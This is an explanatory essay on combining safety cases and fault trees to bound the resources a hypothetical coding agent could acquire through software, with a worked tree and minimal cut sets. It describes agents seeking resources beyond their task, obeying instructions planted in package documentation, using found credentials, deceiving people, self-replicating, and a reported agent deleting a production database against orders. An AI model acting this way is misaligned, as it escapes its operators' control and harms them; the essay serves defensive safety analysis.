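# Using fault trees and safety cases to bound the resources an AI system could acquire through software

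## What safety cases and fault trees are, and how they came to AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A fault tree is a diagram that works back from one unwanted event to the combinations of events that would cause it, joined by AND and OR gates. Engineers first drew fault trees for missiles in the 1960s, and later for aircraft and reactors. Safety cases developed separately in British industry, where the operator of a nuclear plant or an oil platform has to justify its safety to a regulator.

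Since 2024, AI researchers have been adapting safety cases to their own systems. They can combine a safety case with a fault tree to examine how much money, computing power and other resources an AI agent could gain control of through software, and what would have to go wrong first. An agent that acts only through software generally needs such resources before it can do large-scale harm, so a reliable limit on them also limits the harm.

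### Hazards, barriers and gates

Safety engineers give distinct meanings to some words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the standard definitions: a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk is the probability of the harm combined with its severity. An old electric heater in a bedroom is a hazard, and a hazardous event occurs if it sets the curtains alight. A barrier is anything that must fail or be absent for a chain of events to continue, such as a smoke alarm in the bedroom.

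Suppose the event to avoid is a fire that spreads at night before anyone wakes. This is the top event, the one at the head of the tree. For it to happen, a fire must start AND the alarm must stay silent. The alarm stays silent if its battery is flat OR if somebody took it down while cooking and forgot to put it back. The fire, the flat battery and the missing alarm are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. The joints between the levels are gates: an AND gate lets the fault pass upward only if everything below it happens, while an OR gate needs just one of its inputs. As a formula:

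top event = fire AND (flat battery OR alarm taken down)

Two combinations of basic events cause the top event: the fire with the flat battery, and the fire with the missing alarm. Each is a minimal cut set, a set of basic events that together cause the top event and none of which can be left out. No single event is enough, which is what an engineer hopes to find. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a booklet for aircraft designers, gives a similar example, in which a part fails and the monitor that should have detected the failure has also failed.

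Two refinements to the fault tree will matter later. Whether the house has an alarm is a fixed fact rather than a matter of chance, so the analyst enters it as a house event, an input set to true or false. A second alarm adds less protection than it seems to if both run on the same circuit, because one blown fuse disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several barriers fail for one shared reason.

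In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn that a fault tree covers only the faults that bear on its one top event, and only those the analyst judges realistic. They also insist that the tree is a qualitative model first. Analysts often attach probabilities to it, but its logic does not depend on them.

### Fault trees, from missile silos to reactors

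Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 while studying launch control for Minuteman, the US Air Force's intercontinental missile. The Air Force wanted to know how likely a missile was to launch without an order. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from 1963, credits Bell with the idea and turns it into a procedure for all the missile's contractors. In its sample tree, an inadvertent launch means, at minimum, that the silo cover comes off and the first stage ignites. Three branches lead to that event. In the first, a fault starts the final launch sequence from its beginning. In the second, random failures produce the launch events without the sequence. In the third, the system enters the sequence partway through, after random failures have produced the effects of the skipped steps. The plan includes the third branch because the first two can interact.

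The nuclear industry was already looking for a way to estimate accident probabilities in 1953. That year, according to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), a statistics director at General Electric, which ran the Hanford plutonium reactors, proposed studying each small malfunction in a "chain of events" and then combining the results. Within eight months the company saw that it could not get realistic figures. It had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians knew too little about reactors and its engineers too little about statistics. By the late 1960s General Electric had become interested in fault trees, and in 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began the Reactor Safety Study under Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of its own staff. The commission's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final report in October 1975. The study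 was the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment, an analysis that estimates both the likelihood and the consequences of accidents.

NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a one-page history by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock that shares the study's name, recounts that an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible". The NRC disowned the executive summary. Two months later, in 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island melted down. The study had already identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk, so its fault trees had identified the right kind of accident, though their probabilities deserved much less confidence. Fault trees for AI agents are likely to have the same strength and weakness, since failure data are thin there too.

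The Lewis committee had recommended that the NRC use fault trees more widely. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) followed that advice in *Fault Tree Handbook*, which set out what NRC staff had been learning in a short course since 1975. The handbook became the main reference well beyond nuclear power. NASA returned to fault trees late. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation had given an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this put NASA off numerical risk analysis until after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA published its own edition of the handbook in 2002.

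### Safety cases, from Windscale to the railways

Disasters drove much of the adoption of safety cases in Britain. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) begins its history with the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, which led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 (revised in 1965). The Act required licences and a safety case. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases much later, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The railways followed in 1994, when privatisation was splitting one network among many companies. The Ministry of Defence added safety cases to its procurement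 standard in 1996 and later required them for military aircraft. In civil aviation, they became a way to win a regulator's approval for new air traffic services.

Under older rules, a regulator prescribed the precautions and the operator complied. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), written by an official in Australia's offshore safety section, explains that these regimes all require whoever creates the risk to find the hazards, choose the controls and argue that they suffice to an independent regulator who can stop the work. The usual standard in Britain is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an operator may decline a further precaution only if its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Wilkinson thinks most of the value comes from preparing the case. While doing so for a platform built in the 1970s, one operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief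 pipe with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem.

The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is weaker than their wide use suggests. Sujan and colleagues found little published proof of an effect in the petrochemical or railway industries, partly because so much else changed at the same time. They also repeat the criticism, made forcefully in the 2009 review of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, that a badly run safety case becomes a paper exercise. AI developers who adopt safety cases face the same risk.

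### An agent and its permissions

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, now usually a large language model, that works on a task over many steps. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, looks at the result and chooses again. The example here is a hypothetical company that runs a coding agent, and any figures given for it are illustrative. Programmers give the agent bug reports. It reads the company's code, edits files, downloads software packages and runs tests on a rented cloud machine. Some of this requires credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof that the holder is allowed to use it.

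An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the agent's surroundings through which it can act, such as the test machine's network connection. A permission is an authorisation to take a kind of action through an affordance, such as downloading packages over that connection. An affordance can also allow actions that nobody has authorised. For example, the same connection may let the agent reach a cloud provider's sign-up page, which it has no permission to visit. The risk then depends heavily on whether a technical block prevents the visit or the agent's instructions merely forbid it.

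The agent can also combine permissions. Suppose a programmer once saved a cloud password in a file among the code. The agent is allowed to read the code, so it can read the password and could use it to rent more machines. The agent's reach is everything it can get to by using its permissions in sequence, including any it picks up on the way. Its reach can be far larger than the permissions the company thinks it granted.

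An agent acquires resources through software when it uses digital actions to gain control of more resources than it already has. These may be money from a stored payment card or company account, computing power, credentials that open other systems, or copies of the agent running on machines its operator does not control. They may also be people, such as a contractor hired on a freelance site or an employee who follows instructions in a convincing message. These cases count even if the person then acts in the physical world, because the agent reached them through software. Damage that the agent does directly with what it already has, such as deleting the company's database, is a separate hazard and needs its own fault tree.

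A resource bound is a stated maximum on the money, computing power or other resources that the agent can control within a stated time. A developer who claims such a bound has to justify it to others, and the safety case is that justification.

### Safety cases reach frontier AI

By early 2024 a number of researchers and legislators wanted developers of the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier AI, to show that their systems were safe. Few had spelled out what that would involve. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, offered a procedure that March. They modelled it on older engineering methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which the analyst goes through the parts of a system and asks what happens when each one fails. It has six steps:

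1. Define everything the developer wants to deploy (models, other software, the people who run them) and the setting it will work in.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific unacceptable outcomes, for example that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leave the server.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
4. Divide the whole into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one agent plus the classifier that monitors its output.
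5. Argue that each subsystem is unlikely to bring about an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Argue the same for subsystems that interact.

The case succeeds if the estimated probability of a catastrophe during the deployment stays below a threshold, for which they give 0.1% as an example. They use "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

For the last two steps, Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments into four types. An inability argument is that the system is not capable of causing the harm. A control argument is that measures such as monitoring would prevent the system from causing it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system will behave as intended even if it is capable of causing the harm. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust. They expected developers to move through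 these types in that order as their systems grew stronger.

An inability argument must show that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A red team (people who play the attacker) first lists the strategies that a user or the system itself might follow. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies either. The developer trains the system on those tasks, for example with human demonstrations, so that failure reflects a lack of ability rather than a lack of practice. If the system still fails, the developer must also argue that it will keep failing as it learns, or as people modify it, during the deployment. The argument also assumes that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI, a premise that Clymer and colleagues admit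 is shaky. Someone may later write better scaffolding (software around a model that extends what it can do) that lets the system do a task it failed in testing.

In August 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, published *Safety cases at AISI*, which set out a plan to write "sketches" of safety cases for models stronger than any that then existed. The institute held that existing models lacked the capabilities for severe risks such as an irreversible loss of control, so capability tests were a sufficient safety argument. That judgement might not hold for later models. The institute thought nobody yet knew how to write a full safety case for much stronger models.

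In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues name four components of a safety case: objectives, which define what counts as safe enough; arguments that the system meets them; evidence for the arguments; and a scope, outside which the case no longer holds. A reviewer presumes the system unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise. Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument for a widely available model. Its objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Its scope allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting and for a certain amount of further training. If developments exceed those allowances, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be sound, even for near-term systems.

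They also distinguish safety cases from the safety frameworks that several AI companies had begun to publish. A framework is a company-wide policy that typically sets out which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. A safety case covers one system, and it must also explain why following the policy makes that system safe, which may be only an assumption in the policy.

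The institute published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks in November 2024. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues noted that more than eleven frameworks had been published by February 2025, and proposed safety cases as a way to put them into practice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their frameworks. Two international reviews of AI safety, the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report, took their definitions from the two 2024 papers.

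Safety engineers then began to examine what AI researchers had borrowed. Feakins and colleagues, of the University of York, object that most AI safety cases start too late. They argue that an aeroplane is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it did not crash in tests, whereas an AI developer typically trains a model, looks for dangerous behaviour and offers the absence of findings as the argument. They also found one AI safety case that rests a claim directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) attributes the problem to the technology, because aviation and nuclear practice assumes clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and AI agents have none of these. The paper therefore proposes new templates.

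Other researchers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe instructions and missing feedback between a controller and the thing it controls, even where no part has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to AI agents. In one of its scenarios, an agent develops a separate goal of learning more by drawing on the internet and on agents in other systems, which amounts to resource acquisition. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) produced about 250 such scenarios with a language model's help, then condensed them to about 30. In one of the 30, a controller has stopped checking outputs because past ones were fine. Such scenarios can supply a fault tree with events its author would not have thought of.

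### Where a resource bound fits

A resource bound draws on both the agent's inability and the limits its surroundings place on it. Suppose renting servers requires a payment card and an identity check. The coding agent might fail the check because it cannot produce a convincing document. Or it might never reach the check, because the company gave it no card and its network connection leads only to the package registry. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, limits set by the surroundings belong more with control than with inability.

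A new model version may pass the identity check the day it arrives, but the agent will still lack a card until somebody supplies one or it finds one within its reach. Withholding the card also partly answers the York objection, because the company makes that design decision before the agent runs. The objection about unclear boundaries is weaker too, because a company can list the permissions it has granted even when nobody can fully describe the model. In the fault tree, an AND gate joins two events: the agent obtains a card, and the agent passes the check. If a better model makes the second event certain, the bound depends on the card alone.

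## Choosing the event to rule out and the size of the bound

The payment card and the identity check belong near the bottom of a fault tree, and an analyst cannot place them until someone has chosen the top event. "The AI causes a catastrophe" is too vague to serve as that event. A month-long blackout, a leaked pathogen design and a market crash might all count as catastrophes. Their causes have little in common, so a tree that covered them all would grow without end, and two analysts could disagree about whether the top event had happened. PTC's *System Definition*, written for users of a commercial fault-tree program, similarly warns that a vague top event can make the tree far too large and unfocused.

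Writers on AI risk often leave the outcome vague. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost. Four of those 12 end in human extinction, and they acknowledge that its cost is unusually easy to estimate.

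### From a catastrophe to a countable event

Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to phrase the objective as a failure of the system, because people agree about failure more easily than about success. Engineers may disagree about whether a new aircraft that gave up some range for a bigger load is a success, but they agree that a crash is a failure. Failure also suits the method, since every event in a fault tree either happens or does not. Quantities are harder to fit into a fault tree because they vary by degree. A valve can open partway, and an agent can hold any sum of money. Analysts can turn a quantity into an event by setting a threshold. For example, "the agent controls more than $10,000" is either true or false at any given moment.

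A top event about resources has to state what the agent gets, how much of it, by when, and under whose control. Without a deadline, almost any income eventually exceeds almost any bound. An agent that earns a dollar a day, for example, will pass $10,000 in about 27 years. A workable definition of control is that the agent can direct the use of the resource without anyone else's approval. By that definition, money in a contractor's bank account counts if the contractor spends it as the agent asks, but a budget that a manager must release does not count until the manager releases it.

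*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system, including "unauthorized resource acquisition". It defines this as autonomous efforts to obtain external resources beyond authorised boundaries, such as using restricted APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a service), gaining elevated permissions, recruiting human help, and copying out data to establish lasting capabilities. That works for a warning system, where a failed attempt is worth knowing about. The top event in a fault tree has to be an outcome, but this definition covers efforts whether or not they succeed, and it gives neither an amount nor a deadline.

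The analyst must also set the scope, which Stamatelatos and colleagues say includes the version of the system, the period, the starting state of each component and the inputs the analyst takes for granted. They call the tree a snapshot of one configuration. For an agent, the configuration includes the model version, the tools and the permissions on the first day.

### Kinds of resource and what they trade for

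Six kinds of resource cover most of what an agent could gain through software.

| Resource | How to measure it | What it can become | Difficulty in counting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars the agent can spend by the deadline | Anything on sale | Credit limits and unpaid invoices |
| Computing | Processor-hours at the rental price | Paid work, running copies | Prices vary with the chip and the contract |
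| Credentials | The most a holder could spend or run with them | Money, computing, more credentials | Some open things with no price, such as private code |
| Copies of the model | Number running outside the operator's control | Labour | A copy does nothing without computing |
| Human labour | Hours, or the usual fee for the work | Anything that needs a body, a phone or an identity document | People who have been deceived may work for free |
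| Physical goods | Units, or replacement cost | Equipment and materials | Danger has little to do with price |

Wijk (2023), in *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, gives some idea of how these trade against one another. Wijk worked at ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, but wrote the piece in a personal capacity and described it as a rough attempt. One of its proposed test tasks is to build a booking website for a client, modelled on a freelance advertisement offering about $2,000. Six such jobs would bring in more than $10,000 without any crime. In another task, the agent gets $100 and an account on a site for hiring casual workers. It has to get a worker to open an account with a service that solves captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and then connect its browsing tool to that service. The agent spends at most $100 and permanently removes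 a barrier, so the price is a poor measure of what the purchase is worth to it.

Some exchanges involve no money. An agent could obtain a login by sending a deceptive email, or get free computing by infecting computers through a known browser flaw. Wijk also points out that an agent that can hire and manage people may not need the skill to install copies of itself, since it can pay someone who has it.

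To add different kinds of resources together, an analyst can value each at what the agent would have had to pay for it. For example, if processors that run large models rent for $2 an hour, 1,000 stolen processor-hours count as $2,000. The analyst should count each resource only once, when the agent first gains control of it, so an agent that steals $4,000 and spends it on computing has gained $4,000, not $8,000.

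### How much an agent needs in order to replicate

The best-known account of how a small sum could become a large one comes from ARC Evals. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the group studied whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles, which it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". The fear is of a loop in which an agent earns or steals money, rents computing power with it and installs copies of itself there, and the copies earn more money. The loop might end with thousands or millions of copies, and by then it would be much harder to limit what the system could do.

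Wijk turns this into a threshold. The agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, its own weights and code, and a modest amount of money. To pass, it must earn more than it spends on its upkeep, rent more computing, install itself there, deal with the bugs, and end up with replicas that have roughly the resources it began with. It must also be plausibly hard to shut down, either because it hides well or because it can get computing from several unrelated places. Wijk thinks an agent that captured a fraction of the cybercrime or outsourcing industry could accumulate billions of dollars, but nobody can check this in a laboratory. Wijk therefore assumes that an agent able to go from one copy to a few could go on to many.

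Under this model, the sum an agent needs depends on how well it earns. Suppose a copy needs eight processors at the illustrative $2 an hour. Its upkeep is then $384 a day, and it can keep running for

days = money ÷ (daily upkeep − daily earnings)

A copy with $10,000 and no earnings lasts 26 days. If it earns $200 a day, it lasts 54. At $384 a day it covers its costs and can run indefinitely, and above that it can grow, however little it started with. A bound on money therefore restrains a copy that loses money much better than one that makes a profit. In 2023, a developer could assume that copies would lose money because agents failed many simple tasks of this kind, but that assumption is no longer safe.

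People disagree about how much weight the threshold should carry. In a comment on the essay *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, one reader objects that researchers introduced replication mainly as a benchmark, which was easy to measure and roughly tracked other dangers, and that people later mistook it for a danger in its own right. The early use of the idea fits that account. METR, the successor to ARC Evals, presented "this AI model can't autonomously replicate" as a simple, testable safety argument before it analysed the threat as "rogue replication". An agent that passes the threshold is still far from causing a disaster. Chip makers and cloud companies might shut it out of most of the supply of computing power, and it would probably need further abilities or far more resources to threaten a government. The loop is the useful part of the model for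 a resource bound, because it shows which exchanges the tree has to cover.

### How much an agent needs in order to do harm

A team at the RAND Corporation started from the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

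Nuclear weapons would not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Pathogens plausibly could. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, and the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, which is less than the mass of plastic produced worldwide each year.

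The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going once there were no people left to support it.

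In a fault tree, these four would be the inputs to an AND gate. A resource bound could block the second and might make the third harder by limiting what the agent can pay.

The amounts differ greatly between routes. At an illustrative price of $1 a kilogram, 300 megatons of the gases would cost $300 billion, while $10,000 would buy ten tonnes. A bound in dollars rules out buying 300 megatons by an enormous margin. It does much less against an agent that takes over a chemical company's control system, since that agent pays for nothing. The pathogen route may not require any large purchase, because knowledge and a willing helper could matter more than money.

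Staff of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, object in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI already in control of society would need little technology. It could order some people to kill others, as regimes have done in past genocides, and it would have no deadline. If they are right, megatons are the wrong quantity to bound, because the decisive loss comes earlier, when people can no longer take back what the AI holds. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that attempts to contain an AI system may fail if it gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. Both points favour a bound low enough that the operator could still shut the agent down when it exceeds the bound.

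There is no agreement on how low the bound should be. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5 that rise with the spread of incidents, evidence of concealment and the harm done, but the levels include no amounts of money or computing.

Stix and colleagues use dollar figures from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security. It treats a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event if direct losses exceed $100 million, and an attack on data if losses reach $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adopt the higher figure, about $1.4 billion after inflation, to separate lesser incidents from serious ones. However, these figures measure damage, while a resource bound limits the resources an agent can acquire. An agent with $10,000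 would have to do $140,000 of damage per dollar to reach $1.4 billion. That rate would be extraordinary for most spending, but perhaps not for an attack on software that thousands of companies run. A company therefore cannot derive its bound from a harm threshold without also arguing how much damage a dollar can do.

### The coding agent's top event

The hypothetical company now has enough to write its own top event. It plans to run one coding agent for 30 days and gives it a cloud key for renting test machines. The cloud provider cuts off spending on the key at $500 a month. The company chooses this top event:

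> Within 30 days of the start of deployment, the agent controls more than $10,000 in money or computing that nobody allotted to its task.

"The agent" includes its copies and anyone acting on its instructions. Suppose the agent finds a second key, belonging to another team, with $40,000 left in that month's budget. The top event occurs as soon as the agent can use the key, even if it spends nothing.

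Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. If whatever an employee grants counts as "allotted", an agent could get around the bound by persuading employees to grant it more. The company therefore records the allotment on the first day as the $500 key alone. Anything granted later counts towards the $10,000 unless the company stops and redoes the analysis. The allotment itself doesn't count, so the agent may control slightly more than $10,000 in total without the top event occurring.

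The figure is a judgement. It is twenty times the monthly limit on the key, and at the illustrative prices it would not pay for running one large copy for the full 30 days. A bound of $1 million would be easier to defend, especially if the company's entire cloud budget were $200,000, but the agent could then take over that whole budget without exceeding the bound. A bound of $600 would be a stronger claim, but one forgotten gift card or test account could cause the top event, so the company would have to trace many more small leaks to support it.

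### Limits on spending and limits on holdings

The cloud key has a limit on flow, the amount that can pass through it in a month, while the top event concerns a stock, the amount that the agent has gained by a certain date. A limit of $500 a month does not rule out the agent reaching $10,000 in 30 days, because it covers only what the agent spends through that one key. Spending through the key could also exceed $500 in those 30 days. If the allowance renews on the first of each month, a deployment from 15 January to 13 February gets two allowances, or $1,000.

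The agent could also use the machines it rents to earn money, and then invest the proceeds. To turn $500 into $10,000 in 30 days, its holdings would have to grow by about 10.5% a day. Over a year, about 0.8% a day would be enough. A company that extends the deployment without revisiting the bound therefore makes the top event much easier to reach, even if it leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

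A bound on what an agent holds at any one time doesn't limit the total it uses. An agent could steal $4,000, spend it, and repeat this twice, using $12,000 without ever holding more than $4,000. The company can prevent this problem by counting everything the agent gains during the 30 days, including what it no longer has.

### Harms that need no extra resources

Even a bound of zero dollars would not rule out damage that an agent does with what it already has. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped an entire production database after its user had told it to make no changes. An agent could also publish customer records it can already read, or slip a flaw into code that the company then ships. Bounds also add up across agents, so a thousand agents, each just within its own limit, could together control almost $10 million.

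In the NASA handbook's example of a crewed launch, an analyst may need to examine loss of the vehicle, loss of the crew and loss of the mission as separate top events, each likely to produce a different tree. For the coding agent, the most important addition is a second top event, in which any copy of the model runs on a machine that the company cannot shut down. The company sets no minimum value for this event because a copy on an outside machine might control only a few hundred dollars of computing on day 30, far below the bound, and still be earning enough to pay for its computing on day 31, when the bound no longer applies.

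## Building the tree and finding the shortest chains

Once the company has written its top event, an analyst works down from it, asking at each level what would cause the event above. Analysts first considered this an art but soon noticed that successful trees all followed the same basic rules, which Vesely and colleagues set out in the NRC's handbook. Most of the rules are meant to keep the analyst from skipping a cause.

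### Stating each fault and its immediate causes

The analyst writes every event as a fault and states exactly what the fault is and when it occurs. One of the handbook's examples is "Motor fails to start when power is applied." "Motor problem" would be too vague. If the statement is too long for its box on the diagram, the analyst should enlarge the box rather than shorten the statement.

A fault can occur without anything breaking. In an early battle of the American Civil War, General Beauregard sent an officer a message and then two amended versions, each with a different rider. All three riders arrived, but in the wrong order, which harmed the progress of the battle. Vesely and colleagues count this as a fault without a failure. They call it a "command fault" when a part works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Most of the coding agent's faults will be of this sort.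 A cloud key that the agent should not be using still works normally when the agent rents machines with it, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts would find little to put in the tree.

Careful wording also helps the company find gaps. Suppose it first words one event as "the agent seeks resources outside its task". The top event occurs as soon as the agent can use another team's key, which it might come across while reading code for a good reason. An employee might also offer the agent a bigger budget that it never asked for. The agent seeks nothing in either case, so the company changes "seeks" to "seeks or accepts".

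Under each event, the analyst enters only its immediate causes. The handbook calls this the "Think Small" rule and illustrates it with a chain of units. Unit A signals B and C, either of which can trigger D, and D passes the signal on to E. If the top event is "no signal to E", the entry beneath it should be "no output from D". That event then divides into two cases: D receives no input, or D receives its input but is itself broken. An analyst who writes "no input to D" directly under the top event misses the second case. For the coding agent, the immediate causes of "the agent controls more than $10,000" are that the agent seeks or accepts outside resources, some route supplies more than $10,000, and nobody stops it in time. Going straight to "the agent stole a password" would skip these more general causes.

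The analyst should also define all the inputs to a gate before examining any of them further. Otherwise, a team of programmers could easily spend a week on stolen credentials and never write down that a manager might give the agent the money. For the same reason, the analyst should write down an event as the output of every gate and not connect one gate directly to another.

Each input to an OR gate must be a more specific version of the output, while the inputs to an AND gate jointly cause the output. If the output is "The agent controls more than $10,000," then "The agent controls more than $10,000 through a company credential" is a valid input to an OR gate, but "The agent reads a cloud password" is not, because a password with a $500 spending limit leaves the agent far below the bound. When an analyst finds an event under an OR gate that is only a cause of the output, an AND gate is probably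 missing. In this example, the AND gate should join reading the password to the failure of the spending limit.

The analyst stops at events the company can check directly, by running a test or looking at a setting. Other rules cover parts that work normally. One of these, the "no miracles" rule, matters once the company enters the permissions it has granted.

### The coding agent's tree

Following these rules gives the company a tree with three levels below the top event:

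- T: within 30 days, the agent controls more than $10,000 that nobody allotted to its task. This requires all of:
  - M: the agent seeks or accepts resources outside its task
  - D: nobody notices and stops it in time
  - a route supplies more than $10,000. This requires any of:
    - a company credential supplies it, which requires both P and L
    - the agent obtains it on the open internet, which requires both N and S
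    - H: a person with authority hands it over

| Event | Full statement | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| M | During the 30 days, the agent seeks or accepts resources outside its task, by error, because of planted instructions or for a goal of its own | An outsider hides an instruction in a package's documentation, and the agent obeys it |
| D | Nobody notices and stops the agent before it passes the bound | The cost report comes out monthly |
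| P | The agent can use a spending credential | The company gave it one, or it found another in the code |
| L | The spending limit on that credential is absent or fails | The credential belongs to a team with $40,000 left to spend |
| N | The agent can reach the open internet | Someone widened the test machine's network access and forgot to undo it |
| S | The agent is able to earn or take $10,000 there before the deadline | It does freelance programming, or empties a stranger's account |
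| H | A person with authority hands the resources over | A manager approves a plausible request for a bigger budget |

This tree can miss an agent that combines routes. An agent that took $6,000 through a credential and earned another $5,000 online would exceed the $10,000 bound, but the tree records only whether each route supplied $10,000 by itself. The company can fix this by lowering the figure for each of the three routes to $3,333, because three amounts no larger than that cannot add up to more than $10,000. For simplicity, the example keeps the $10,000 figure, so it describes an agent that relies on one route.

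Using the same D for every route also hides a difference in how long staff have to notice. An agent earning money online might need weeks to reach $10,000, which gives staff many chances, but finding another team's key puts it over the bound at once. Vesely and colleagues advise that when one fault changes the conditions for another, the statement of the second should include the first, as in "nobody stops the agent, given that it has found another team's key". A fuller tree would have a separate version of D for each route.

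### Reducing the tree to minimal cut sets

Boolean algebra, the algebra of statements that are either true or false, turns the drawing into an equation. A dot stands for AND and a plus sign for OR:

T = M·D·(P·L + N·S + H)

The brackets multiply out as they would in ordinary arithmetic:

T = M·D·P·L + M·D·N·S + M·D·H

Each term is a minimal cut set, so there are three: {M, D, P, L}, {M, D, N, S} and {M, D, H}. The seven events can be true or false in 128 combinations, of which 23 cause the top event. Each of those 23 contains at least one of the minimal cut sets, so an analyst can examine three sets instead of 23 combinations.

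No letter appears twice in the tree, which makes the reduction easy. When a letter does repeat, the analyst needs two laws that ordinary arithmetic lacks. The first is X·X = X, since an event that happens "and also happens" has just happened. The second is X + X·Y = X: if X is enough by itself, the combination of X with Y adds nothing. Vesely and colleagues apply them to a tree with an AND gate at its head:

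T = (A + B + C)·(C + A·B)

Multiplying out and deleting repeats gives A·C + A·B + B·C + C + A·B·C. Since C is enough by itself, every longer term containing C drops out, leaving

T = C + A·B

They read the result as a reactor's water supply. C is a valve that fails closed, and A and B are pumps that fail to run. The water stops if the valve closes or both pumps fail. The valve alone can therefore cause the top event, although the AND gate at the top of the original tree suggests that two separate faults are needed.

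The coding agent's tree could mislead the company in the same way. Suppose the spending limit and the alert that staff rely on both use the same billing data. Let B be the event that the data stop arriving, l any other reason for the limit to fail, and d any other reason for nobody to notice. Then

D·L = (d + B)·(l + B) = B + d·l

and the credential route gains the cut set {M, P, B}. Three events now do what seemed to need four, because one of them disables two barriers. An analyst can find this by hand in a small tree and uses software for a large one. Two analysts may also draw trees that look quite different and still be equivalent, which they can confirm by checking that both have the same minimal cut sets.

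### What the cut sets establish

If the tree is complete, no single event or pair of events in the company's list is enough to cause the top event. This follows from the tree's logic and implies nothing about how often the events occur. If all three events in {M, D, H} were common, the top event would be common too.

The length of a cut set also depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the events. If the company split D into "the alert doesn't fire" and "nobody reads the cost report", every cut set would grow by one event, but the agent would be no safer. Lengths are comparable only within a tree whose events are about equally detailed.

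The cut sets are more informative about what the bound depends on. M and D appear in all three. A cautious company may decide that an agent will sooner or later go after something it shouldn't, and treat M as certain. The sets then shrink to {D, P, L}, {D, N, S} and {D, H}. If the company also stops trusting its staff to notice in time, and treats D as certain, the sets shrink to {P, L}, {N, S} and {H}, so persuading one manager is enough to cause the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that cut sets with a single event are often weak links and the natural place to spend money on improvements.

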